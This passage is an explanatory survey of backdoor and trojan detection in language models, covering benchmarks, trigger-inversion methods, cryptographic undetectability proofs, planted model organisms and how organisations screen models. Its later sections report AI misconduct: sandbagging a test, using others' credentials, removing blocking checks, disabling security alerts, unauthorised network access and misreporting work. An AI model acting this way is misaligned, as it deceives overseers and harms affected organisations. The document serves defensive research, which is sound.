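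The 2023 edition moved to language models, and entrants had to recover triggers. In 2024, Rando and colleagues ran a separate contest to find universal jailbreak backdoors, which are triggers that make a language model comply with any harmful request. Entrants in that contest knew the models contained trojans, whereas an ordinary defender does not know whether a model contains one.

### How hard the attacker trained the model

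Benchmark developers tend to plant trojans with standard training settings. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested whether detectors depend on those settings. They used two trigger inversion methods for text classifiers, PICCOLO and DBS, and a classifier that takes summary statistics of a model's weights as input. Among 140 sentiment models from TrojAI, PICCOLO detected 81% of the trojaned ones, and DBS and the weight-based classifier each detected 69%.

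The researchers then trained their own trojaned models on film reviews and on hate speech, using a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure as the trigger. They tested three detectors on all six combinations, for 18 comparisons. Training more intensively than usual on the poisoned data made trojans harder to detect in 12 of the 18, as did training less intensively. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate on the hate speech models fell from 100% to 0%.

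PICCOLO was the best of the three detectors on TrojAI's models, but even with the standard settings it detected almost none of the trojans in the film review models, which used new data. An average over a large benchmark can hide failures like this one.

Yan and colleagues attribute the weight classifier's failure to its training examples, which were models with ordinary training settings. The weights of the heavily trained models were far outside the range in those examples. Adding models trained at varied intensities might fix this, though they did not test the idea. Their experiments used only one base model, RoBERTa, and only trojans that cause a wrong classification, so the effect could be larger or smaller in chatbots.

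TrojAI's testers found a related effect in large language models. They trained probes to recognise when a trojan was active, using prompts with and without the known trigger. The probes' best AUROC averaged 0.998 when the poisoned examples had always put the target text straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. Learning rate and length of training were almost uncorrelated with the probes' success. This does not necessarily contradict Yan and colleagues, since the correlation can be close to zero even if too much and too little training both make detection harder.

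### ToxScreen

ToxScreen, a benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, gives the defender less to work with than most earlier tests did. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model, knows nothing about the trigger, and does not know whether the model contains a trojan.

The benchmark contains about 800 trojaned models made from six chatbots with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The trojans make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, adopt a very negative tone, or speak badly of one public figure. Some triggers are fixed strings, such as the token "pls" or a sentence giving the year as 2027. Others are references to Joe Biden, prompts written in Gen-Z slang, or any discussion of the chosen public figure. For every configuration, the researchers also trained a clean model on the same data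 without the poisoned examples.

Not all of the trojans work well. The strongest one for a negative tone succeeded 85% of the time in Qwen3-4B but only 5% in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A detector that ranks triggers by success rate could not be expected to rank such a weak one highly.

Three methods search for the trigger with gradients. One of them, GCG, adjusts five tokens to maximize the probability that the model begins its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that overcome a model's safety training whether or not it has a trojan. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which describes a similar benchmark, also warns that a search for trojans is likely to find jailbreaks.

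Hughes and colleagues did better with a simple look-up. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

This measures how well the look-up ranks a trigger that is already on the list, not whether a defender could discover it. The researchers added the trigger to the list themselves and inserted every candidate where the trigger had been during training, a position a defender would not know. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would contain a particular one-token trigger only about 19% of the time. A defender could instead test the whole vocabulary, which would require about 19 million answers per position, but this would not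 cover longer triggers or triggers based on writing style.

Ranking the trigger first is also not always informative. The trigger ranked first in one Qwen3-4B model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, but 97% of the random tokens had the same effect. In another Qwen3-4B model, so many ordinary tokens led to harmful answers that the trigger ranked 345th. For the look-up to recover the trigger, the trojan must be effective and the trigger must also be clearly more effective than everything else on the list, so Hughes and colleagues' statement that the look-up works wherever the trojan is effective is too strong.

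They point out that a chatbot that almost any token can jailbreak is itself suspicious, even if nobody finds the trigger. Another possible warning sign is a change in the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This score differed by up to 10% from the matched clean model's, while scores on other benchmarks hardly changed. But the defender in this setting has no matched clean model, so they would not know what score to expect.

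### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

If a search returns dozens of strings that produce the feared behaviour, the defender needs a way to tell which, if any, is a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues propose a test based on curvature, meaning here how the model's sensitivity to its weights changes with the input.

The calculation starts with a number *B* for how strongly the model represents a behaviour, such as refusing a request:

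B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d.

Here θ stands for the weights of the last few layers, *x* for the input, *h* for the activation at a chosen layer and position, and *d* for a direction associated with refusal. The gradient of *B* with respect to θ shows which weights the refusal depends on. The method then measures how this gradient responds to small changes in the input:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

The largest singular value of *M*, written σ₁, is the strongest response that any small input change of a given size can produce. When a model refuses a request in the normal way, σ₁ is large. A trigger seems to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, so that σ₁ falls. For each candidate *c*, the curvature ratio is

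ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone).

If σ₁ is 5 for the prompt alone and 1 once the candidate is added, the ratio is 0.2. A jailbreak can also make the model comply, but it usually leaves the ratio closer to 1.

The researchers kept only candidates that produced the behaviour at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of at most 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, they give a ratio cutoff of 0.70 when describing their method, so they may have chosen the more lenient value after seeing the results. A test on new models with a cutoff fixed in advance would show how much this matters.

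The ratio can also reveal trigger phrases that the attacker never planted. A Llama model trained to comply with harmful requests that referred to Joe Biden also complied with those that mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time, and the ratios for these phrases were between 0.14 and 0.22. This helps a defender, who would only need to guess the general subject. But the defender still has to find candidate phrases before using the ratio to test them.

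### Screening many models

Anyone who screens a public repository also has to deal with false alarms, because most of the models are presumably clean. If a share π of the models have trojans, and the detector has detection rate *D* and false positive rate *F*, the share of its alarms that are correct is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

If 100 of 10,000 models had trojans, the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues would find about 88 of them at its measured detection rate of 87.8%. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 99 of the 9,900 clean models, so fewer than half of the models it flagged would have trojans.

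The 1% false positive rate is an assumption. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as about 21%. At that rate, there would be roughly 2,000 false alarms, and only about 4% of all alarms would be correct. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean models without a false alarm.

The table applies the same calculation to the three detectors that Yan and colleagues tested on TrojAI's sentiment models, 70 of which were clean.

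| Detector | Clean models flagged | Trojans found out of 100 | False alarms among 9,900 | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 4% | 81 | 396 | 17% |
| DBS | 17% | 69 | 1,683 | 4% |
| Weight classifier | 0% | 69 | 0 to about 415 | 14% to 100% |

The weight classifier's figure is a range because it was tested on only 70 clean models. All of these figures assume that the repository's models resemble TrojAI's, and the results on film reviews and hate speech are good reason to doubt that.

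Running a second detector on the flagged models could remove most of the false alarms if its errors were independent of the first detector's. In the example with 88 correct and 99 false alarms, such a detector with the same error rates would flag about 77 of the trojaned models and only one of the clean ones. But detectors often make the same mistakes, as those of TrojAI's teams did on some of the clean models, so a defender would do better to follow up with a different kind of evidence, such as a reconstructed trigger that an investigator can try on both the flagged model and clean ones.

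## Are some trojans provably impossible to detect?

Better detectors might fix many of the failures in these benchmarks, but some trojans would defeat any detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain kinds of model, assuming standard cryptography is secure.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own records, but the company keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the classifier approve it. The trigger depends on the key, so it need not be a fixed phrase or patch that a defender could find on a list of candidates.

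### What "undetectable" means

A detector's advantage is

|P(it flags a trojaned model) − P(it flags a clean model)|,

which is the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate. The clean models come from the training procedure that the client asked for. A trojan is undetectable if every detector that runs in a feasible time has a negligible advantage. More exactly, the running time may grow only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, and the advantage must shrink faster than one over any polynomial.

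Black-box undetectability requires this only of detectors with black-box access, while white-box undetectability requires it even of detectors that have all the weights.

The black-box theorem covers every classifier, whatever procedure trained it. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The trigger resembles a digital signature. Only the holder of a private key can sign messages, but anyone can check a signature with the public key. Similarly, the trojaned classifier recognises a valid trigger, but only the holder of the key can make one.

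Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a defender who reads the weights cannot feasibly find an input on which the trojaned and original models differ, which is a stronger result than the definition requires. Trigger inversion is therefore infeasible against such a trojan, and seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. But the theorem does not guarantee that the checking mechanism is hidden, so someone who studies the weights might notice it.

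### Hiding a trojan from someone who has the weights

The white-box theorems cover much simpler models. One covers random Fourier feature networks, which have a single hidden layer of random weights that training doesn't change. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are infeasible to solve, an assumption that some modern encryption also relies on. A second theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. This one assumes it is infeasible to find a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

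In both cases, the attacker can follow the requested training procedure on the client's own data and tamper only with the random numbers. A client could in principle supply those numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the company used them. Such proofs take much more computation than the training itself, and they don't help a client who is also paying for the company's expertise in choosing how to train.

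These theorems need the clean weights to come from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights of pre-trained models do not. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object to the lattice-based result because someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's, so the trojan is still undetectable but gives the attacker no special power.

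Their own theorem covers deep networks and does give the attacker such a power. It has three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers to *m*.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The trojan lets its owner take any input and find a different one with almost the same output, which could make a recognition system treat two different images as a match. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can feasibly find two inputs whose outputs are that close. This power is narrower than the loan company's ability to choose the output.

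The undetectability part of the theorem needs no cryptographic assumption. Even with unlimited computing power, a detector's advantage is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a million inputs compressed to 100, this bound is about 0.01, so the detection rate could exceed the false positive rate by only about one percentage point.

### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

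A defender may have an easier task if the attacker has to use the trojan in front of them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about a class *F* of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. Chance draws the trigger *x** from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function *f** from *F*. It must differ from *f* at *x** but on no more than a share ε of inputs from *D*.
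4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f** with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on further random inputs. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose each function in *F* answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original function that answers 1 on it and an altered function that answers 1 on a different input. This would amount to removing a trojan, and the defender could not tell whether it had been given the original or the altered function.

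For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and *d* is the VC dimension of *F*. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in *F* can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is at least *t*" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule labels the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. The proof puts the best confidence between 1 − 15*d*ε and 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2, but never below one half. With *d* = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, it is between 98.5% and about 99.95%. If ε is 1%, the defender can do no better than toss a coin.

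The defender wins by relearning the function. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from that sample and uses it to predict the answer for the given input. Altered answers are rare, so most small samples contain none. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

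VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, so with unlimited computing power, defending and learning are about equally hard. This is no longer true when the defender has to work in polynomial time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from random examples, the class is efficiently defendable, but the converse is false. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a class of random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid alteration to make. They also describe a version in which the attacker always has a valid alteration and the defender can still recognise it, but they have no natural example yet.

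Some classes are not efficiently defendable, including the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express any calculation a computer can do in feasible time on inputs of a given length. This result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, the defender can hardly do better than guess, even when given both the function and the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender would almost always succeed, because the function and trigger contain enough evidence and the only obstacle is the time needed to extract it.

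### A decision tree as a small example

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits of its input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. For uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that only counts the questions on the path that the given input takes. If trees have at most *s* leaves and ε < δ²/*s*², the defender rejects when

2^(−number of questions) ≤ δ/s.

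If trees have at most 64 leaves and δ = 1/16, then δ/*s* is 1/1,024, so the defender rejects any input that needs ten or more questions. In the original tree, a random input reaches any given leaf at that depth or deeper with probability at most 1/1,024. There are at most 64 such leaves, so the false alarm rate is at most 1/16.

Suppose the trigger takes *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the altered one. All inputs that match it on those questions get the same wrong answer, and they make up at least 2^−(*a*+*b*) of all inputs. The attacker may change the answers on less than δ²/*s*², or 2^−20, of all inputs, so *a* + *b* must exceed 20. With probability at least 15/16, the trigger takes at most nine questions in the original tree. It then takes at least 12 in the altered one, and the defender catches it.

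The defence is faster than learning because it never runs the tree on any other input. It checks whether the answer depends on an unusually specific rule, much as mechanistic anomaly detection looks for an unusual mechanism. But an attacker may be able to disguise such a rule. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula that is wrong on a single input, but in which every step receives each combination of its own inputs at least an eighth of the time, so checking each step for rare combinations would not find the fault.

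### Removing a trojan that nobody can find

People wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that something similar is possible with trojans. They start from a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program work out

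(x + u) + (y − u).

The program makes three calculations on randomised inputs, and all three are right about 61% of the time (0.85³ ≈ 0.61). Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same idea works on models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. For an input that an attacker may have chosen, the defender picks two other points on a line through it, each distributed like an ordinary random input. The trojan seldom affects the model's answers at such points, so the defender extrapolates from them to estimate the answer at the original input. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median of the estimates.

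This method needs only black-box access and no new training data, but it magnifies ordinary errors. With *n* input features, the model's usual error must be about 20*n* times smaller than the error the user can accept, or 2,000 times smaller for 100 features. The inputs must also be spread evenly over a convex region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have a version for polynomials, where the errors grow much faster with the degree. Another version produces a whole clean model for certain functions of random bits, including shallow decision trees.

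The security conditions apply to the task rather than the suspect model, so an attacker cannot violate them by building a cleverer trojan. The user must also check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of labelled examples. But no one knows how to express a chatbot's correct behaviour as a nearly linear function of evenly distributed inputs.

The 2022 paper also proposed averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of the input. This works if the correct answer changes smoothly and the noise is larger than the change made by the trigger. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a trigger that makes a bigger change. Further training may also fail to remove a trojan. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that every network has a slightly deeper equivalent that gradient descent leaves unchanged, although a client who tried to fine-tune such a network would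 notice that it had not changed.

### Proving that a small network has no trigger

Formal verification tries to prove that no trigger of a specified kind exists. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) does this for networks that recognise handwritten digits. Given a patch size and a target digit, it aims to certify that no patch of that size, in any position, makes the network output the target digit on at least 90% of images.

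The method takes five random images and calculates a range containing every value each neuron could have for any patch colours. The set is safe if these ranges show that no single patch can make the network classify all five images as the target digit. A patch with a 90% success rate would work on all five images in about 59% of sets (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), so if such a patch existed, at most about 41% of sets could be safe. In a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, ruling out such a patch took 95 sets for the digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2.

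The proof for each set is exact, but the conclusion about the network is statistical, with error rates set at 1%. The calculated ranges are also wider than the true ones, so the method is sometimes inconclusive. It found working patches for some networks that nobody had poisoned. These patches are natural trojans in the sense used here.

The certificate assumes that the attacker puts the same patch in the same place on every image. It does not cover triggers calculated separately for each input, such as those in the signature-based theorem, so the two results are compatible. Pham and Sun expect input-specific triggers to be much harder to rule out, because doing so would also mean proving that no adversarial examples exist.

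### Do the theorems apply to trained language models?

| Result | What the defender has | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, black-box | Queries | Any classifier | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, white-box | Weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Hard lattice problems, or hard pattern-finding problems |
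| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks that meet three conditions | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the attacker's exclusive power |
| Christiano and colleagues | Full function and a suspect input | Boolean circuits of polynomial size | One-way functions and obfuscation |

Language models meet some of the conditions. A user who downloads one accepts weights that a stranger could have set in any way, and the black-box theorem covers any model used as a classifier. Other researchers have built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, so the architecture alone offers no protection.

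The white-box theorems fit language models poorly, because training changes all of a model's layers and the resulting weights follow no known distribution. A 2024 extension uses obfuscation to cover language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues note that even its clean models must contain obfuscated circuits. A defender who expected an ordinary model would presumably find these circuits suspicious. Obfuscation is also still impractical, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*.

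Most known trojans in language models come from poisoned data, and the theory for these is more favourable to the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only through the labels, meaning which examples get the target response. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

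Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one number in a secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new sequences, and the defender's models recognised it with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, accuracy stayed at about 50% for both sides. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

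The defender needs representative examples of triggered inputs, which are usually the hardest thing to get. In another experiment, Kaneko used trigger inversion to propose likely examples, with the target output already known. This worked well when the trigger required one or two strings, but most runs failed when it required ten. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs or edit the weights. It removes one possible obstacle to reconstructing a trigger, but it doesn't provide a way to discover that a model has one.

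A further impossibility result concerns detectors that are meant to work against every attacker. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, allow any clean data distribution and any poisoned one that barely overlaps with it. If there are |X| possible examples, a detector can keep its error rate at or below α in every case only if the number of training examples is at least about

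√(β|X| log(1/(2α))),

where β is the largest overlap allowed. For greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, |X| is about 10^1888. With β = 0.1 and an error rate of 25%, the training set would need more than 10^900 pictures. This holds even if the detector sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly.

The result means that every detector has some attack that defeats it, but not necessarily the same attack for each. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in particular settings. Scanners such as BAIT do well when the target output is a fixed, memorised string. The theorems matter most to someone who buys a model from a capable and hostile supplier, because that supplier can choose the trojan after studying the detectors.

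Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training, in which nobody plants a trojan, would produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in the informal sense of being very hard to understand. They also doubt that relearning would help with unplanted behaviour, since a similar learning process would have produced it. However, a developer has the training data and a record of the whole training run, which the defender in the game does not. In their circuit construction, a defender who had the original secret key could easily recognise the trigger.

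## Do results on planted behaviour carry over to models in real use?

Almost every detection rate in the earlier sections comes from model organisms, which researchers trained to have a known fault. These rates are informative about other models only if a planted fault closely resembles one that arises in ordinary training, and there are reasons to doubt this. A planted fault may be unusually easy to find. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject left traces that Minder and colleagues could detect even when the model processed unrelated text, and MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that their probe worked so well because of how they had planted the trojan. A planted fault can also be unusually hard to find, for instance if the training damaged the model's ability to explain its answers.

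### One quirk, seven ways to train it

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up.

Each quirk had seven versions. Six came from fine-tuning a finished model on example conversations, synthetic documents or pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), in each case with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, called integrated, the researchers changed some of the data in the model's own preference training and repeated that stage, which is closer to how a fault might arise by accident. They could do this because the developers of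 one of the models, OLMo 2, had published all its training data.

A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk appeared at rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. They also made 96 more models by distillation, training clean models from a different family on the answers of models with the quirks. The table shows how often an investigator who did not know the quirk could identify it with an activation oracle, the tool that answers questions about activations.

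| How the model learned the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all versions | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated version only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model fine-tuned with DPO | 6.0% |
| Distillation from an integrated model | 4.8% |

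The models misbehave about equally often, but the success rate varies more than eightfold. Szablewski and colleagues think fine-tuned models may be easier to interpret partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A distilled model is trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers, so it learns the quirk without that style.

Few patterns were consistent apart from the low scores of integrated and distilled models. The ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to another, and sometimes from one base model to another. The submarine quirk was harder to find after training on newly generated data for the same behaviour. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, mixing in unrelated data had mostly removed the traces. Here it lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Shuffling the order of the training data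 had little effect, so the differences are probably not just chance.

The best results also tended to come from comparing a model with its unaltered parent, but many commercial models have no suitable parent. All of these results come from very small models with harmless quirks, and the integrated method changes only one stage of training. The researchers expect faults from earlier stages to be even harder to detect.

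### Damage to the test models

Training a model to misbehave can have side effects that change how well a tool works. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose three checks before using a model organism to test detectors. It should show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and rarely otherwise. It should keep the knowledge and conversational ability of its parent model. Its written reasoning and activations should also look natural. They test the reasoning by asking another language model to tell it from the parent's. The best possible result is that this judge is right only half the time, which is no better than chance.

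They applied these checks to 80 of the models from *Pando*, the comparison of white-box and black-box methods discussed earlier. On a scale where 100% means indistinguishable from the parent, the models scored 85.7% for conversation and 46.7% for natural reasoning. One model, trained to answer only yes or no, gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. An auditor who relied on prompting would do badly with such a model, but might do better with a commercial chatbot that had learned the same rule. Retraining the models with DPO restored much of what they had lost.

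The damage also predicted how well some tools worked, including the logit lens, which passes an activation from a middle layer through the model's final step to see which words it makes most likely. The logit lens improved most on the *Pando* models that regained the most knowledge and conversational ability. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, its performance correlated with general knowledge (0.76) and conversational quality (0.61). The logit lens can therefore look worse on a damaged model than it would on an intact one.

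Wang and colleagues then built their own models, in which a patient's sex, age or race biased the answers to medical questions. One model chose lower doses for Asian patients. They had an investigator agent audit 163 of these models. Race bias was the easiest to uncover and age bias the hardest. All three white-box tools helped the agent identify race bias, but adding a vector for honesty made it slightly worse at identifying age bias.

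Here the link between damage and detection depended on the type of bias. The activations of race-biased models revealed more about the bias when more of the models' medical knowledge was intact (a correlation of 0.49), while those of gender-biased models revealed less when conversational ability was better (−0.40). These are only correlations, and they differ in sign, so a tester cannot correct a detection rate by adding a fixed allowance for damage.

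A cheap repair is to move the altered model's weights part of the way back towards its parent's:

W = (1 − q) × W_parent + q × W_altered.

Setting *q* to 1 gives the altered model, and setting it to 0 gives the parent. For one model with age bias, reducing *q* to 0.8 left the biased behaviour about as common as before, while values of 0.6 or less weakened it too much. Medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the parent's level as *q* fell. Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing general chat data into training, because it made the models' reasoning less natural in every comparison. In one set of models trained this way, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% in the parent.

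Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training usually made a quirk harder to read, whereas Wang and colleagues often found that models closer to their parents were easier to read with the logit lens. These results are compatible because a model can keep all its abilities and still have learned its quirk in an artificial way. Together, they mean that a detection rate measured on model organisms could be too high or too low for models in real use.

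### Why researchers still use planted behaviour

Nobody knows how many faults a commercial model has, so nobody can count how many a tool missed. Auditing games and benchmarks such as AuditBench avoid this problem by using planted faults, which neither group of critics proposes to give up. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways, including distilled ones, and reporting how often each model shows its planted behaviour.

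This question matters in practice because developers cite experience with deliberately altered training in their safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. One of the four supporting claims appeals to Anthropic's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes". That experience is good evidence only to the extent that a fault from ordinary training would be about as visible as one planted on purpose.

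Investigators can at least confirm individual findings in commercial models. Checking them gives some idea of how many of a tool's alarms are correct, but not of how many faults it misses.

### What investigators have found in commercial models

The best-confirmed finding from a model's internals still concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian. Explanations of its activations suggested a fault in the training data, and researchers then found the faulty examples.

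Findings about whether a model suspects a test are harder to confirm. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that explanations of Opus 4.6's activations indicated such suspicion in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model seldom mentioned it on most of them. Occasional false explanations could produce a rate of 5%, so exceeding it is weak evidence of suspicion. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* singles out an earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic suppressed the model's representations of being tested and misbehaviour became more common in some of the tests.

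Anthropic also used white-box methods on Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that model's system card (the developer's published report on a model's testing), describes an automated search through training transcripts for unusually strong sparse autoencoder features. The search found cases of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one episode, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active at words such as "dishonest". The transcript confirms that the model proposed this workaround, but describing the feature as guilt is an interpretation. The search flagged activations above the 99th percentile, a threshold that some transcripts will exceed even if nothing is wrong, so someone still has to read the flagged transcripts.

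A separate analysis of the same model's destructive actions found that positive emotions reduced deliberation and made such actions more common. Investigators would probably not have guessed this from the transcripts alone.

Most other findings come from what models did or wrote. The Decoder describes a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in which a model worked out all ten correct answers to a test in its written reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of them to wrong answers. Comparing the reasoning with the submission was enough to expose this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that its auditor agents, which keep changing a task until a model misbehaves, found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user. Investigators can verify these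 actions in the logs, but because the auditor agents searched for situations that would produce them, the findings do not show how often they happen in ordinary work.

OpenAI found another case by monitoring its own staff's use of an agent. A user had told the agent not to send Slack messages, and it disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too.

### Incidents on real systems

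Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained the fourth incident. The company noticed them only while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. This search found the same four incidents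 and no others as severe.

Finding all four known cases is somewhat reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it ran the second search.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so testing had already revealed them, but this was not enough to prevent the harm.

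### Trigger-like behaviour in released models

None of these findings involved a secret trigger. Gaperon-8B switches from English to French after three Latin words, but its developers planted that trigger for research and disclosed it.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, is a less clear case. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, even if they were irrelevant to the programming task. About 19% of its programs had serious vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned no such subject, compared with about 27% when the prompt placed an industrial control system in Tibet.

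In the terms used for trojans, that is an attack success rate of 27% and a false trigger rate of 19%, a far weaker effect than attackers normally aim for. It would also be easy to miss, because a tester would have to think of mentioning Tibet and then compare about 200 programs with that detail and 200 without it before the expected gap reached two standard errors.

CrowdStrike did not show that anyone had planted the behaviour, and considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Its researchers suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have had this side effect, much as training on insecure code produced emergent misalignment in other models. The vulnerabilities are the same for people who use the code whichever explanation is right, but to decide between them researchers would need the training data, or versions of the model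 from before and after it was trained to follow those rules.

### How organisations screen models now

An organisation that downloads a model usually starts by checking its provenance. A checksum or digital signature can confirm that the files are the ones the publisher released, but the publisher may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. Repositories such as Hugging Face also scan uploaded files for malware. These scans can catch commands hidden in some file formats that run when someone loads the model, but they do not check how the weights make the model behave. Scanners for trojans in the weights exist, including Microsoft's, but as earlier sections showed, their results hold only for certain kinds of trigger and target.

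Developers have more access and rely mainly on tests of behaviour. OpenAI runs fixed tests for known problems, such as bypassing restrictions or misleading users about obstacles. It also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses auditor agents to look for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. When an audit reveals a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and turns it into a new test.

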